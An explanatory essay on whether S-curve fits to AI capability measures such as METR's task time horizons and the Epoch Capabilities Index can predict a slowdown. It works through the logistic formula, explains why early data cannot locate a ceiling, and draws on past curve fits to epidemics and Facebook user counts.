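# Do S-curve fits to AI capability trends predict a slowdown?

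## What does it mean to say that AI progress will follow an S-curve?

An S-curve starts out almost exponential, then bends and levels off at a ceiling. Mathematicians also call it a sigmoid, and its most common form is the logistic curve. The running total of cases in an epidemic usually follows an S-curve. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), the term comes up mostly in the slogan "all exponentials eventually become S-curves."

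People use the slogan to dispute forecasts that extrapolate exponential growth. A forecaster plots some measure of AI capability against the date, finds that it has grown exponentially for several years, and extends the trend until it reaches a level that would matter. A critic replies that no exponential lasts, draws a curve that flattens out below that level, and infers that AI will never reach it, or at least not soon. The blogger Scott Alexander describes this exchange in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He concedes that the slogan is "technically true" but objects to the critic's inference.

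The inference runs together at least four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Growth ends some day.
2. Growth slows. The growth rate of a named measure falls and stays lower, though still above zero, while the measure is in the range that the forecast is about.
3. Growth slows by a stated date.
4. Growth stops at a stated level, and the measure never passes it.

The slogan rests on a physical argument. Growth uses up energy, materials and money, and the supply of each is finite, so growth can't go on forever. This is a good argument that growth will end some day, but it doesn't support the later claims on the list. Growth may end far above the level at issue, in which case the critic's second line is wrong everywhere that matters. Growth may also continue at its full rate until it hits an obstacle, then stop without slowing gradually first. Nor can the argument be used to predict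 when growth will end, because it holds equally well in every year.

### The exponential and the logistic formula

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time:

h(t) = h0 × exp(rt)

Here h(t) is the level at time t, h0 is the level at the start and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln(2)/r, or about 0.69/r, and it never changes. The logistic curve adds a brake:

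h(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t0 is the inflection point, the date when growth in absolute units is fastest. Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 beside it, so the curve is very nearly an exponential with growth rate r. At t0 the term equals 1, so the level h is half of K. Afterwards the term shrinks towards zero and h approaches K without reaching it. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 - h/K), so a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at nine tenths of its original rate.

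Take an infection that doubles every three days in a town of 10,000 people, all of whom catch it in the end. At first nearly everyone whom an infected person meets is still healthy. Later most of them have already had it, and new cases dry up. Starting from one case on day 0, the two formulas give these totals:

| Day | Logistic, K = 10,000 | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 101 | 102 |
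| 30 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 5,079 | 10,321 |
| 50 | 9,123 | about 104,000 |
| 60 | 9,906 | about 1,050,000 |

From day 40 on, the exponential column shows more cases than the town has inhabitants, so the critic of exponentials is right in this example. But his argument relies on knowing K, which he gets from the town's population register, not from the case counts.

In terms of the formula, the slogan means that K is finite. Predicting a slowdown by a given date also requires some idea of t0, and predicting a stop at a given level requires a value for K. For a given present level and initial growth rate, K fixes t0, and each doubling of K postpones the inflection point by about one doubling time. In a town of 20,000, the inflection point comes on day 43 instead of day 40.

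This connection gives some support to people who use the slogan. A country of ten million people has a ceiling a thousand times higher than the town's, but near-exponential growth lasts only thirty days longer there. Fast growth gets close to even a very high ceiling fairly soon, provided that the ceiling doesn't move.

### What the curves are fitted to

"AI progress" isn't a quantity, so fitting a curve to it requires choosing a measure. The simplest is accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve levels off once AI systems master the benchmark, whether or not the systems keep improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years. Developers then write a harder test. Second Thoughts'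 *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (May 2025) explains that the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so forecasters can't combine them into a long trend. A plot of speech recognition scores in 2013 might have helped someone predict the 2015 scores, but it wouldn't have shown that reading comprehension was about to improve rapidly.

#### METR's time horizon

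METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, avoided the problem by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the score is calculated.

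METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then has the AI agent attempt every task in six separate runs. The agent nearly always succeeds on the shortest tasks and mostly fails on the longest, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(-b(log H - log d)))

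where d is the human time for the task and b sets how steeply success falls off. When d equals H the probability is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon.

This curve is also logistic, so it is easy to confuse with an S-curve of AI progress, but its horizontal axis is task length rather than time. It produces one number for one model and has no bearing on whether the series of those numbers will ever level off.

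A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent may reliably succeed on some and fail on others. METR ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained, mostly software work, and can be scored by a program. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project. There is little data on how long people take on the longest tasks. In the suite it released in January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more,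 and estimated the others.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster pace at four months. Using its January 2026 task suite, METR estimated doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024, which correspond to yearly growth factors of roughly 3.6, 7 and 17. The 89-day estimate is the least reliable because it rests on at most 11 record-setting models, the previous task suite gave 109 days for the same period, and in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. These estimates are only precise enough to say that the doubling time since 2024 has been about four months or less.

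OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Anyone who expected an early slowdown in 2019 because AI progress "will follow an S-curve" would have missed nearly ten-thousandfold growth. As in the epidemic example, raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays the inflection point by just under six years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and by a little over three years if it doubles every four.

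#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI instead combined results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method depends on some models having taken more than one test. When several models have taken the same two, their results show which test is harder, and a chain of such comparisons can link an easy test from 2022 to a hard one from 2026 that no 2022 model could have attempted.

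Psychologists who compare exams face the same task, and the tool they use is an item response model, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) writes out the formula for a related index of mathematical ability. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(-a_j(θ_i - b_j)))

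where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The ECI works with whole benchmarks in place of single questions, but the idea is the same: each benchmark has its own S-shaped curve of expected score against ability, and the fit places all the curves and all the models on one line.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says the scale has no maximum. It scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

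Epoch AI found that the best models advanced by about 8 points a year on this scale before April 2024 and about 15 after it, though it warned that the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a later analysis, using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI dated the faster trend from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It estimated 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI also estimates that time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

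These analyses test whether progress accelerated, and they can't show whether an S-curve would describe it better. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight curves, none of which has a ceiling. Epoch AI also cautions that the measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training.

The ECI trend is a straight line, not an exponential. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, close to METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023. (This agreement is weaker evidence because both measures draw heavily on programming tasks.) The same succession of models can therefore trace an S on a single benchmark, a straight line on the ECI and an exponential in time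 horizons. The slogan doesn't apply to the ECI, which has no exponential trend, and a slowdown there would mean a slope that stays below 14 points a year. A prediction that AI progress will follow an S-curve is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure.

### The dispute over the slogan

Alexander grants that technologies run into limits, and gives the airspeed record as one example of a curve that levelled off. But he objects to the habit of assuming that a trend is about to bend. He points to United Nations projections that repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten, to forecasts that made the same mistake about the growth of solar power, and to an S-curve that a Wharton team fitted to METR's data in early 2026, which he says the next model release contradicted. He thinks critics who claim to understand what drives AI progress should produce a model of it, with figures for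 the growth of data centres and the improvement of algorithms. Otherwise, they should fall back on a neutral default such as the Lindy rule, which gives a trend an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has.

His examples show that competent forecasters can repeatedly misjudge when a trend will bend, but not how often this happens, because he chose them as notable mistakes. He also acknowledges that South Korea's birth rate may have flattened since.

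Defenders of the slogan make their best case when they use it to criticize exponential models rather than to forecast. They argue that any exponential will eventually fail, so a forecaster who draws one without indicating where it fails has given an incomplete model. Readers then plan as if the line went on forever, and the forecaster isn't blamed for the omission. A curve with a ceiling at least has the right overall shape, and its author must commit to a level and a date that others can check.

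The usual reply is that a model can be good over a limited range. Engineers treat the force of a spring as proportional to its stretch, which works as long as the stretch is small. A guessed ceiling can also make a forecast worse, if it puts the present at the halfway mark when it is really at one percent. This reply is fair for a forecast of the next year or two, but much weaker for one that runs through ten more doublings. For the longer forecast, the defenders reasonably demand that the forecaster list the inputs that growth depends on and say how fast they are running out, which is nearly the same list that Alexander asks the critic for.

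## How does predicting a slowdown differ from predicting a stop?

Anyone who extends a logistic curve into the future predicts a stop, even if they only mean that growth will slow. To see why, write E for exp(-r(t - t0)), so that h = K/(1 + E). Differentiating with respect to time gives

dh/dt = rKE / (1 + E)² = r × h × (1 - h/K)

because K/(1 + E) is h, and E/(1 + E) is 1 - h/K. This is growth in absolute units, such as hours per month. Dividing by h gives the growth rate, r(1 - h/K).

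The growth rate falls from the start, though at first too little to notice. It is still 99% of r when the level is 1% of the ceiling. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, the rate is r/2 and one doubling remains.

By the same formula, if the growth rate has fallen to a fraction g of its original value, the level is already at 1 - g of the ceiling. Suppose a forecaster expects METR's time horizon to go from doubling every four months to doubling every seven. The growth rate would fall to 4/7 of its original value, so on a logistic curve the horizon would then be at 3/7 of its ceiling and could grow only by another factor of 2.3. If the horizon were 16 hours at that point, the ceiling would be about 37 hours. A logistic curve therefore can't represent a forecast that seven-month doublings will continue for years.

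The exact factor is specific to the logistic. The Gompertz curve is an S-curve that also has a ceiling but approaches it more gradually. Its inflection point is at 37% of the ceiling, so it can still grow 2.7-fold from there.

### Curves that slow without a ceiling

Growth can also slow in ways that involve no ceiling at all. Four common ones are:

| Curve | Level at time t | Growth rate | Successive doublings |
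| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential at a lower rate s | h0 × exp(st) | s | All equally long, but longer than before the slowdown |
| Power law | a × t^n | n/t | Each takes 2^(1/n) times as long as the last |
| Linear | h0 + ct | c/h | Each takes twice as long as the last |
| Logarithmic | a + b × ln(t) | b/(th) | Each takes longer than the last by an ever larger factor |

On each of these curves, the quantity eventually passes any given level, though it may take a very long time. Suppose the time horizon is 16 hours one year after growth turns logarithmic, and gains another 16 hours whenever the elapsed time doubles. It reaches 32 hours after two years and 48 after four, but needs about 690 years to reach 167 hours. For someone planning for the next few decades, it makes little difference that this is a slowdown rather than a stop.

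### What a slowdown does to a threshold

The 167 hours are a working month, the threshold that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses for its main extrapolation. The paper counts working hours because people can't work around the clock. It uses a month partly because new employees start to add value after about that long, so an AI system with a one-month horizon might learn the context of a job as a new employee does.

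For an illustration, start from a horizon of 16 hours, the level above which METR calls measurements with its current tasks unreliable. If the horizon is doubling every four months at that point, it's gaining about 2.8 hours per month. Four possible continuations are:

| Path from 16 hours | Horizon after two years | Time to reach 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 4 months | 1,024 hours | 13.5 months |
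| Doubling every 7 months | about 172 hours | 24 months |
| Linear growth at the starting pace | about 83 hours | 54.5 months |
| Stop | 16 hours | never |

Slowing from a four-month to a seven-month doubling time delays the one-month threshold by only about ten months, although it leaves the trend about one-sixth as high after two years. Even linear growth, a far more severe slowdown, delays the threshold by less than three and a half years.

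The delay is longer for higher thresholds. Reaching a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 28 months if horizons double every four months and 49 months if they double every seven, but 60 years if growth is linear. Expecting linear growth is therefore a weak argument against forecasts of one-month horizons but a strong one against forecasts of one-year horizons.

The effect of a ceiling depends mostly on whether it lies above or below the one-month threshold of 167 hours. Take a logistic curve that starts at 16 hours with the same growth rate as the four-month path. If its ceiling is 334 hours, twice the threshold, the horizon reaches 167 hours after about 16 months, only three months late. With a ceiling of 200 hours, it takes about 22 months. With a ceiling of 160 hours, it never reaches the threshold. Two critics who put the ceiling at 160 and 200 hours would draw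 very similar curves, but the first would predict that one-month horizons never arrive and the second would expect them within two years.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated the delay for a more realistic case. In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use computing power. Since both computing power and time horizons grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if computing power grows half as fast, the horizon does too. They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028.

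In this forecast, AI systems can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than under the simple trend. The second delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen during the years when growth is slow.

The model has no ceiling, so it could predict a stop only if computing power stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues checked the assumed relationship on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. It held reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top that they partly attribute to how the largest models were trained. They also assume that AI won't speed up research enough to make computing power matter less. If it does, the delay would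 be shorter.

A slowdown also leaves earlier gains in place. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons had been doubling every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025. It guessed that they would return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. Two years at the faster pace produce 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, so horizons would still be about ten times longer than if they had doubled every seven months throughout. If the forecast is right, AI will reach each later threshold about two years earlier than on the seven-month trend, despite the slowdown.

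### Slower on which scale?

Two people can look at the same curve and disagree about whether it is slowing. On the logistic curve with a ceiling of 334 hours, the horizon grows by 2.8 hours per month at the start and by 15 hours per month at the inflection point, more than five times as fast. Over the same period, its percentage growth rate halves. The inflection point is therefore the steepest part of the curve on a plot in hours, but the curve shows a pronounced bend on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line.

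Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data in hours. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025 and interpret the progress since September 2024 as the nearly straight middle section of the curve. This interpretation is compatible with very rapid gains, which they call undeniable. They argue that a plateau and continued exponential growth are both plausible, and that the data alone can't rule out either. Their conclusion is more cautious than a forecast read directly from the curve, which levels off at only twice its height at the inflection point.

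Percentage growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no meaning because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score would change the growth percentages without changing anything about the models. A gain of 14 points is 10.8% of 130 and 8.8% of 160, so a model series that advances in a straight line appears to slow down when its growth is measured in percentages. Epoch AI therefore advises readers to look only at relative changes in slope.

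If 5 ECI points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did when Epoch AI launched the index, the slope of the ECI is proportional to the horizon's growth rate. A return to seven-month doublings would then lower the slope from 14 points a year to about 8.6. At the same ratio, if the ECI levels off 40 points above its present value, the horizon would still double eight more times, from 16 hours to 4,096 hours, or about two working years. An S-curve in ECI points can therefore level off far above thresholds that an S-curve in hours, with its inflection point at the present level, would never reach.

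In May 2026, many people on social media were alarmed when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model wasn't far off the existing trend on the ECI. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought progress had suddenly sped up, but it's a poor reason to expect slower progress over the next few years. If the link between the two measures holds, staying on the ECI trend would mean that horizons double about every four months.

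#### The dispute over the word "exponential"

Percentage scores have prompted a similar argument. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, published charts of four benchmarks with exponential curves drawn through the scores. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 essay, objects that all four scores have a maximum of 100%. On GDPval, which compares AI output with that of human experts, Mollick's curve stood at 87% in early March and doubled every 237 days. It would have passed 100% around 21 April, but AI can't beat the experts more than 100% of the time. Mollick had written on social media that he "technically" meant logistic improvement. The essay replies that the distinction matters because logistic growth levels off.

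The essay is right that an exponential can't describe a percentage for long. But it also concludes that the logistic shape is evidence of "slowing improvement in AI", and this doesn't follow. Consider the odds of a correct answer, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. If a score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, then

p / (1 - p) = exp(r(t - t0))

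so the odds grow exponentially and never slow down. When the odds double every four months, a model series that starts at 50% scores 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97% in turn. The gains in percentage points shrink from 17 to 3 while the odds keep doubling. "Logistic" and "exponential" are both correct descriptions of this series, on different scales. Whether either scale is a natural measure of capability is a harder question, and the shape of the curve can't answer it.

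### What a testable claim must name

A prediction that "AI progress will slow" can survive almost any result, because its defender can choose the scale afterwards. To be testable, it has to name:

- the measure, including the set of tasks and the success rate
- the scale, such as hours, doublings or ECI points
- the size of the fall, with the growth rate before and after
- the date by which growth will have slowed, and the period over which people should measure it

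*METR Time Horizons* comes close to this standard because it gives a measure, both doubling times, and a two-year range. The comments on the post show why the success rate belongs on the list. One commenter thought the 80% horizon had already returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model, while another saw no such clear slowdown at 50%.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If so, those extrapolations are a bad guide to real research work. But the shortfall isn't evidence of a slowdown in the sense used here, because growth can fall short of a forecast without slowing. To show a slowdown, Naam would need to compare the June-to-October growth with earlier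 growth on the same kind of work.

The period has to be long enough for the two growth rates to produce visibly different results. After one year, a horizon that doubles every four months is only 2.4 times as long as one that doubles every seven, and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone spanned more than a factor of four. After two years, the ratio between the two horizons is six. Comparing several models helps because their estimates share many of the same errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that a set of unusually easy tasks raises the estimates for all models together, so the slope of the trend is more certain than the horizon of any single model.

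A suitable prediction of a slowdown would be that METR's 50% horizon will take at least seven months to double among record-setting models released in 2027 and 2028. It has doubled about every four months since 2024. METR would need longer tasks to test this prediction, because its current ones can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Anyone who predicts that growth will stop also has to specify the ceiling. That makes the prediction much easier to refute, because one reliable measurement well above the ceiling is enough. Confirming it is harder, since a year without progress might be a stop or just a long gap between releases.

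## Why can early data not show where a curve will bend?

A forecaster who predicts a stop needs a ceiling, and the obvious way to get one is to fit a logistic curve to the data so far and read off K. This works poorly unless growth has already slowed noticeably. Long before the inflection point, the 1 in the denominator of the logistic formula hardly matters, and dropping it leaves

h(t) ≈ K × exp(-r × t0) × exp(rt)

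which is an exponential. On a logarithmic plot it is a straight line. The slope of the line gives r and its height gives the product K × exp(-r × t0), but K and t0 affect the line only through that product. A ceiling twice as high, with an inflection point one doubling time later, produces the same line. Statisticians call K and t0 non-identifiable in this situation, because many pairs of values fit the data equally well.

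Collecting more data from the same early period hardly helps. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) derives the same approximation for a model of biological growth and concludes that early data can't identify the maximum size. Its test case has 22 observations, all from the first five days.

### How small the early signs are

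The ceiling does leave a trace, because the 1 is small rather than zero. The exponential that the logistic follows at the start is K × exp(r(t - t0)). Dividing the logistic by this matching exponential gives

1 / (1 + exp(r(t - t0))) = 1 - h/K

so the logistic falls short of the exponential by exactly the fraction h/K. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% lower, and at the inflection point it is half as high.

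Suppose a quantity started out doubling every four months. The table compares three possible ceilings, with all levels given as multiples of today's:

| Ceiling | Shortfall today | Time to inflection | Level in 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 13 months | 4.7 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 27 months | 7.5 | 39 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 40 months | 7.9 | 60 | 339 |
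| None | 0 | never | 8 | 64 | 512 |

To tell these cases apart today, a forecaster would have to detect a shortfall from the original exponential of 10% or less. METR's 95% interval for one recent time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, roughly a factor of 2.5 either side of the middle. With that much uncertainty, a forecaster could rule out the exponential only once the shortfall reached about 60%. By then the horizon would be at about 60% of its ceiling and past the inflection point.

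Averaging over many models reduces the error. If the errors were independent, it would take about 80 estimates of this quality to detect a 10% shortfall, and about 9,000 to detect a 1% shortfall. These counts may be too high, since part of METR's error affects all models alike and cancels when forecasters compare them. But they assume that the forecaster already knows the matching exponential, when in practice he has to fit one to the same data, and the fit absorbs most of the shortfall. For example, with the lowest ceiling in the table and seven error-free measurements, one every four months over the past two years, the best-fitting exponential doubles every 4.1 months instead of every four and misses no point by more than 3%.

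### When the shape is unknown too

Perfect measurements would solve the problem for a true logistic, since any stretch of a logistic curve, however short, determines the rest of it. But *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out that there is usually no reason to suppose that the process is logistic. In a logistic, the growth rate falls in a straight line as the level rises. The paper also considers curves that follow

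dy/dt = min(1, 2 - 2y/L) × y

where L is the ceiling. Here the growth rate stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half of L, and only then starts to fall. A curve with a ceiling of 1 and a curve with a ceiling of 5 that start at the same level are identical until they reach 0.5. Even perfect data from before that point couldn't separate them.

Even data that extend to the inflection point don't determine the rest of the curve. The same paper draws curves that coincide up to their inflection point and then level off at different heights, and others that approach the same ceiling at very different speeds.

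The problem also survives a change of formula. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020) uses a variant in which the number of cases is

N(t) = N∞ × (t/tc)^p / (1 + (t/tc)^p)

when the count starts from zero. N∞ is the final total, tc is the centre of the curve and p controls its steepness. When t is much smaller than tc, this is close to (N∞ / tc^p) × t^p. Early cases then follow a power law instead of an exponential, but they still determine only p and the ratio N∞ / tc^p. A larger epidemic with a later midpoint fits just as well.

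### How early forecasts have fared

To test how far S-curve fits could be off, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis generated logistic data, added random noise, and fitted some 35,000 curves to stretches of different lengths. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives the resulting rule of thumb that the ceiling is uncertain by less than 20%, at 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. The rule therefore supports a usable estimate of the ceiling only once the data reach the inflection point, which is the curve's halfway point.

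The ceiling becomes much harder to estimate when less of the curve is available. *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (Debecker and Modis, 2020) returns to fits of simulated data that used only the first 20% of the curve. Among these fits, a growth rate 10% lower could go with a ceiling twice as high. This follows from the formula for the current growth rate, r(1 - h/K), where r is the original growth rate, h is the current level and K is the ceiling. At 20% of the ceiling, the quantity is growing at 0.8r. If the ceiling is twice as high, the quantity is at only 10% of it and growing at 0.9r, so an r that is 11% lower gives the same current growth. To choose between the two ceilings, the forecaster has to know the original growth rate to within a few percent. This is close to a best case, since the simulated data really were logistic.

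Logistic fits made late in a curve can be very precise, but they leave little of the curve to predict. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic to the cumulative amount of crude oil that the United States has produced by the traditional method. The data cover 85% of the curve, whose midpoint was in June 1976, and the ceiling is uncertain by only 2.8% at 95% confidence. Debecker and Modis acknowledge that such predictions become less interesting as they become more accurate.

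Fitted curves also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reports this bias in fitting programs after more than 15,000 fits to historical data, and adds that uncertain data make it worse. He compensates by weighting the data in several ways and keeping the fit with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. When two critics, Golden and Zantek, published the miss, Modis replied that 18% was within the expected error at 95% confidence, given an uncertainty of 10% per data point. If so, the miss doesn't refute the method, but it does confirm that even an experienced user who corrects for the bias can forecast too low.

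#### Epidemics

Many people fitted S-curves to COVID-19 outbreaks that were still under way. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* used outbreaks that had already ended in regions of China to test how reliable such fits are. The size of the error depended on how far along the curve the data reached.

Among countries whose first wave of Covid-19 was nearly over, Debecker and Modis took the 25 with the most infections and compared early and final curves for each. The early curves used data up to the peak in daily cases, which is the inflection point, or steepest part, of a logistic curve. Even with data up to that point, they generally put the ceiling below the eventual total. Debecker and Modis attribute the excess to lockdowns, which they think prolonged the epidemics and so raised the number of infections. The comparison alone can't establish that cause, since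 a fit that was biased low would also leave an excess.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone can forecast an epidemic's peak. They added confinement to a standard epidemic model, so that healthy people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another. In this model, confinement always bends the curve of active cases. Cases then peak and decline if confinement is strict enough; otherwise, they keep growing exponentially at a slower rate until the virus starts to run out of people to infect. Near the threshold between these outcomes, the same early data are compatible with both.

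They fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, eighteen days after schools closed. The model fit past cases well, and it implied a 26% chance that the measures then in place would bring cases to a peak and a 74% chance that they would only slow the growth. Cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because events with a 26% chance often happen, and Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. But anyone who had taken the visible bend as proof that a peak was coming would have been far too confident.

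Even error-free data left the forecast uncertain. Castro and colleagues generated such data from the model itself, with settings under which confinement slows the epidemic without stopping it, lengthening the doubling time from under two days to about a month. The fit to the growing phase still produced a wide range of possible futures, with a 3% chance that confinement would succeed. Adding more data didn't always narrow the range. After the actual peak in Spain, the fitted dates for the end of the epidemic still spanned about three months.

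Castro and colleagues also object that logistic and Gompertz curves always level off, so a forecaster who fits one has assumed, before looking at the data, that growth will stop.

### Why a good fit doesn't settle the matter

A fit to Facebook's user numbers shows how strong the statistical evidence for a ceiling can look. To value the company before it went public, Cauwels and Sornette (2011), in *Quis pendit ipsa pretia*, fitted curves to 15 published user counts, from 1 million in December 2004 to 750 million in July 2011. An exponential fitted the counts up to February 2010 well, but its error roughly tripled when they added the last two counts. A logistic reduced the error on the full data from 0.16 to 0.02, and they rejected the exponential (p < 0.001). They concluded that the data were already sufficient to bracket the ceiling. Their best estimate was 0.84 billion users, and their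 more optimistic scenarios used the upper confidence limits, 1.11 billion at 80% and 1.82 billion at 95%.

Facebook announced that it had passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2012 and 2 billion in June 2017. Cauwels and Sornette were right that exponential growth had ended. User numbers rose by 50% in the year to July 2011 and by an average of about 18% a year over the next six years. But their test only compared a logistic with an exponential, so it gave good evidence of a slowdown but little evidence of where the ceiling was. There was a sign of this in their own fits, where more than doubling the ceiling to 1.82 billion raised the error only to 0.037, still far below that of the exponential.

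Squared error can't be used to decide between an exponential and a logistic, because an exponential is a logistic with an infinite ceiling. A logistic with a free ceiling can therefore always match the exponential's squared error, and its error will usually be slightly lower because it also fits some of the noise.

R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, is even less informative, because almost any rising curve accounts for most of the variation in steeply rising data. In the earlier example with seven error-free points and a ceiling ten times today's level, the exponential is the wrong model, yet its R-squared on a logarithmic scale is above 0.999.

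#### Penalties for extra parameters

Statisticians correct for the logistic's built-in advantage by charging for each extra parameter. The Akaike information criterion, a common choice, is

AIC = 2k - 2 ln(L)

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood, meaning the probability of the data under the best-fitting curve. A lower AIC is better, so adding a ceiling pays only if it raises ln(L) by more than 1.

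If the seven measurements in the example have errors of about 10% each, the real bend in the curve adds only about 0.1 to ln(L). Errors would have to be about 3% for it to add 1. The criterion will therefore usually select the exponential, although the data come from a logistic with an inflection point 13 months away. That choice is sensible because the data don't justify estimating a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

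#### Tests on new data

In an out-of-sample test, the forecaster fits each curve to the data up to some date and compares its predictions with later data. A curve that fits well only because it matches noise tends to fail this test. Facebook reached one billion users, more than the base-case ceiling, fifteen months after the last user count in the fit.

However, the test covers only the period of the held-back data. In the table, the curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 differ by only 6% one year ahead, so a one-year test couldn't distinguish them, but after three years they differ by a factor of four. A curve that predicts one year best is therefore only weakly supported as a forecast for the next ten.

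Leave-one-out tests are even weaker evidence of where a curve will bend. The forecaster removes one observation at a time and predicts it from all the others, which can include later ones, so the test mostly measures how well a curve fills gaps in the data. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four trend shapes, one of them saturating, to METR's data. The four score about equally well on a test of this kind, although their forecasts diverge.

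### What decides when the data do not

If several ceilings fit about equally well, the forecast depends mostly on how likely the forecaster thought each one was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. Bayes' rule for two candidate ceilings is

odds after the data = odds before the data × (likelihood under the first / likelihood under the second)

When the two likelihoods are nearly the same, the odds hardly change.

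Suppose two forecasters agree that the ceiling is between 10 and 1,000 times today's level. One considers every value in that range equally likely, which gives a 9% chance that the ceiling is below 100. The other considers a ceiling between 10 and 100 as likely as one between 100 and 1,000, which gives a 50% chance. With a four-month doubling time, a ceiling below 100 means an inflection point within 27 months. The first forecaster therefore sees about a 9% chance of an inflection point by then and the second about 50%, and early data will do little to reduce that difference.

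A forecaster who fits a curve by least squares doesn't have to state a prior, but he may have to set limits on the ceiling, K, to get a stable answer, and those limits can act as a prior. Modis warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting constraints allow.

Modis also explains that a logistic is justified when something multiplies and competes for a limited resource. This is a reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. If another source gives the height, as the population register did for the town's epidemic, early data are enough to date the inflection point.

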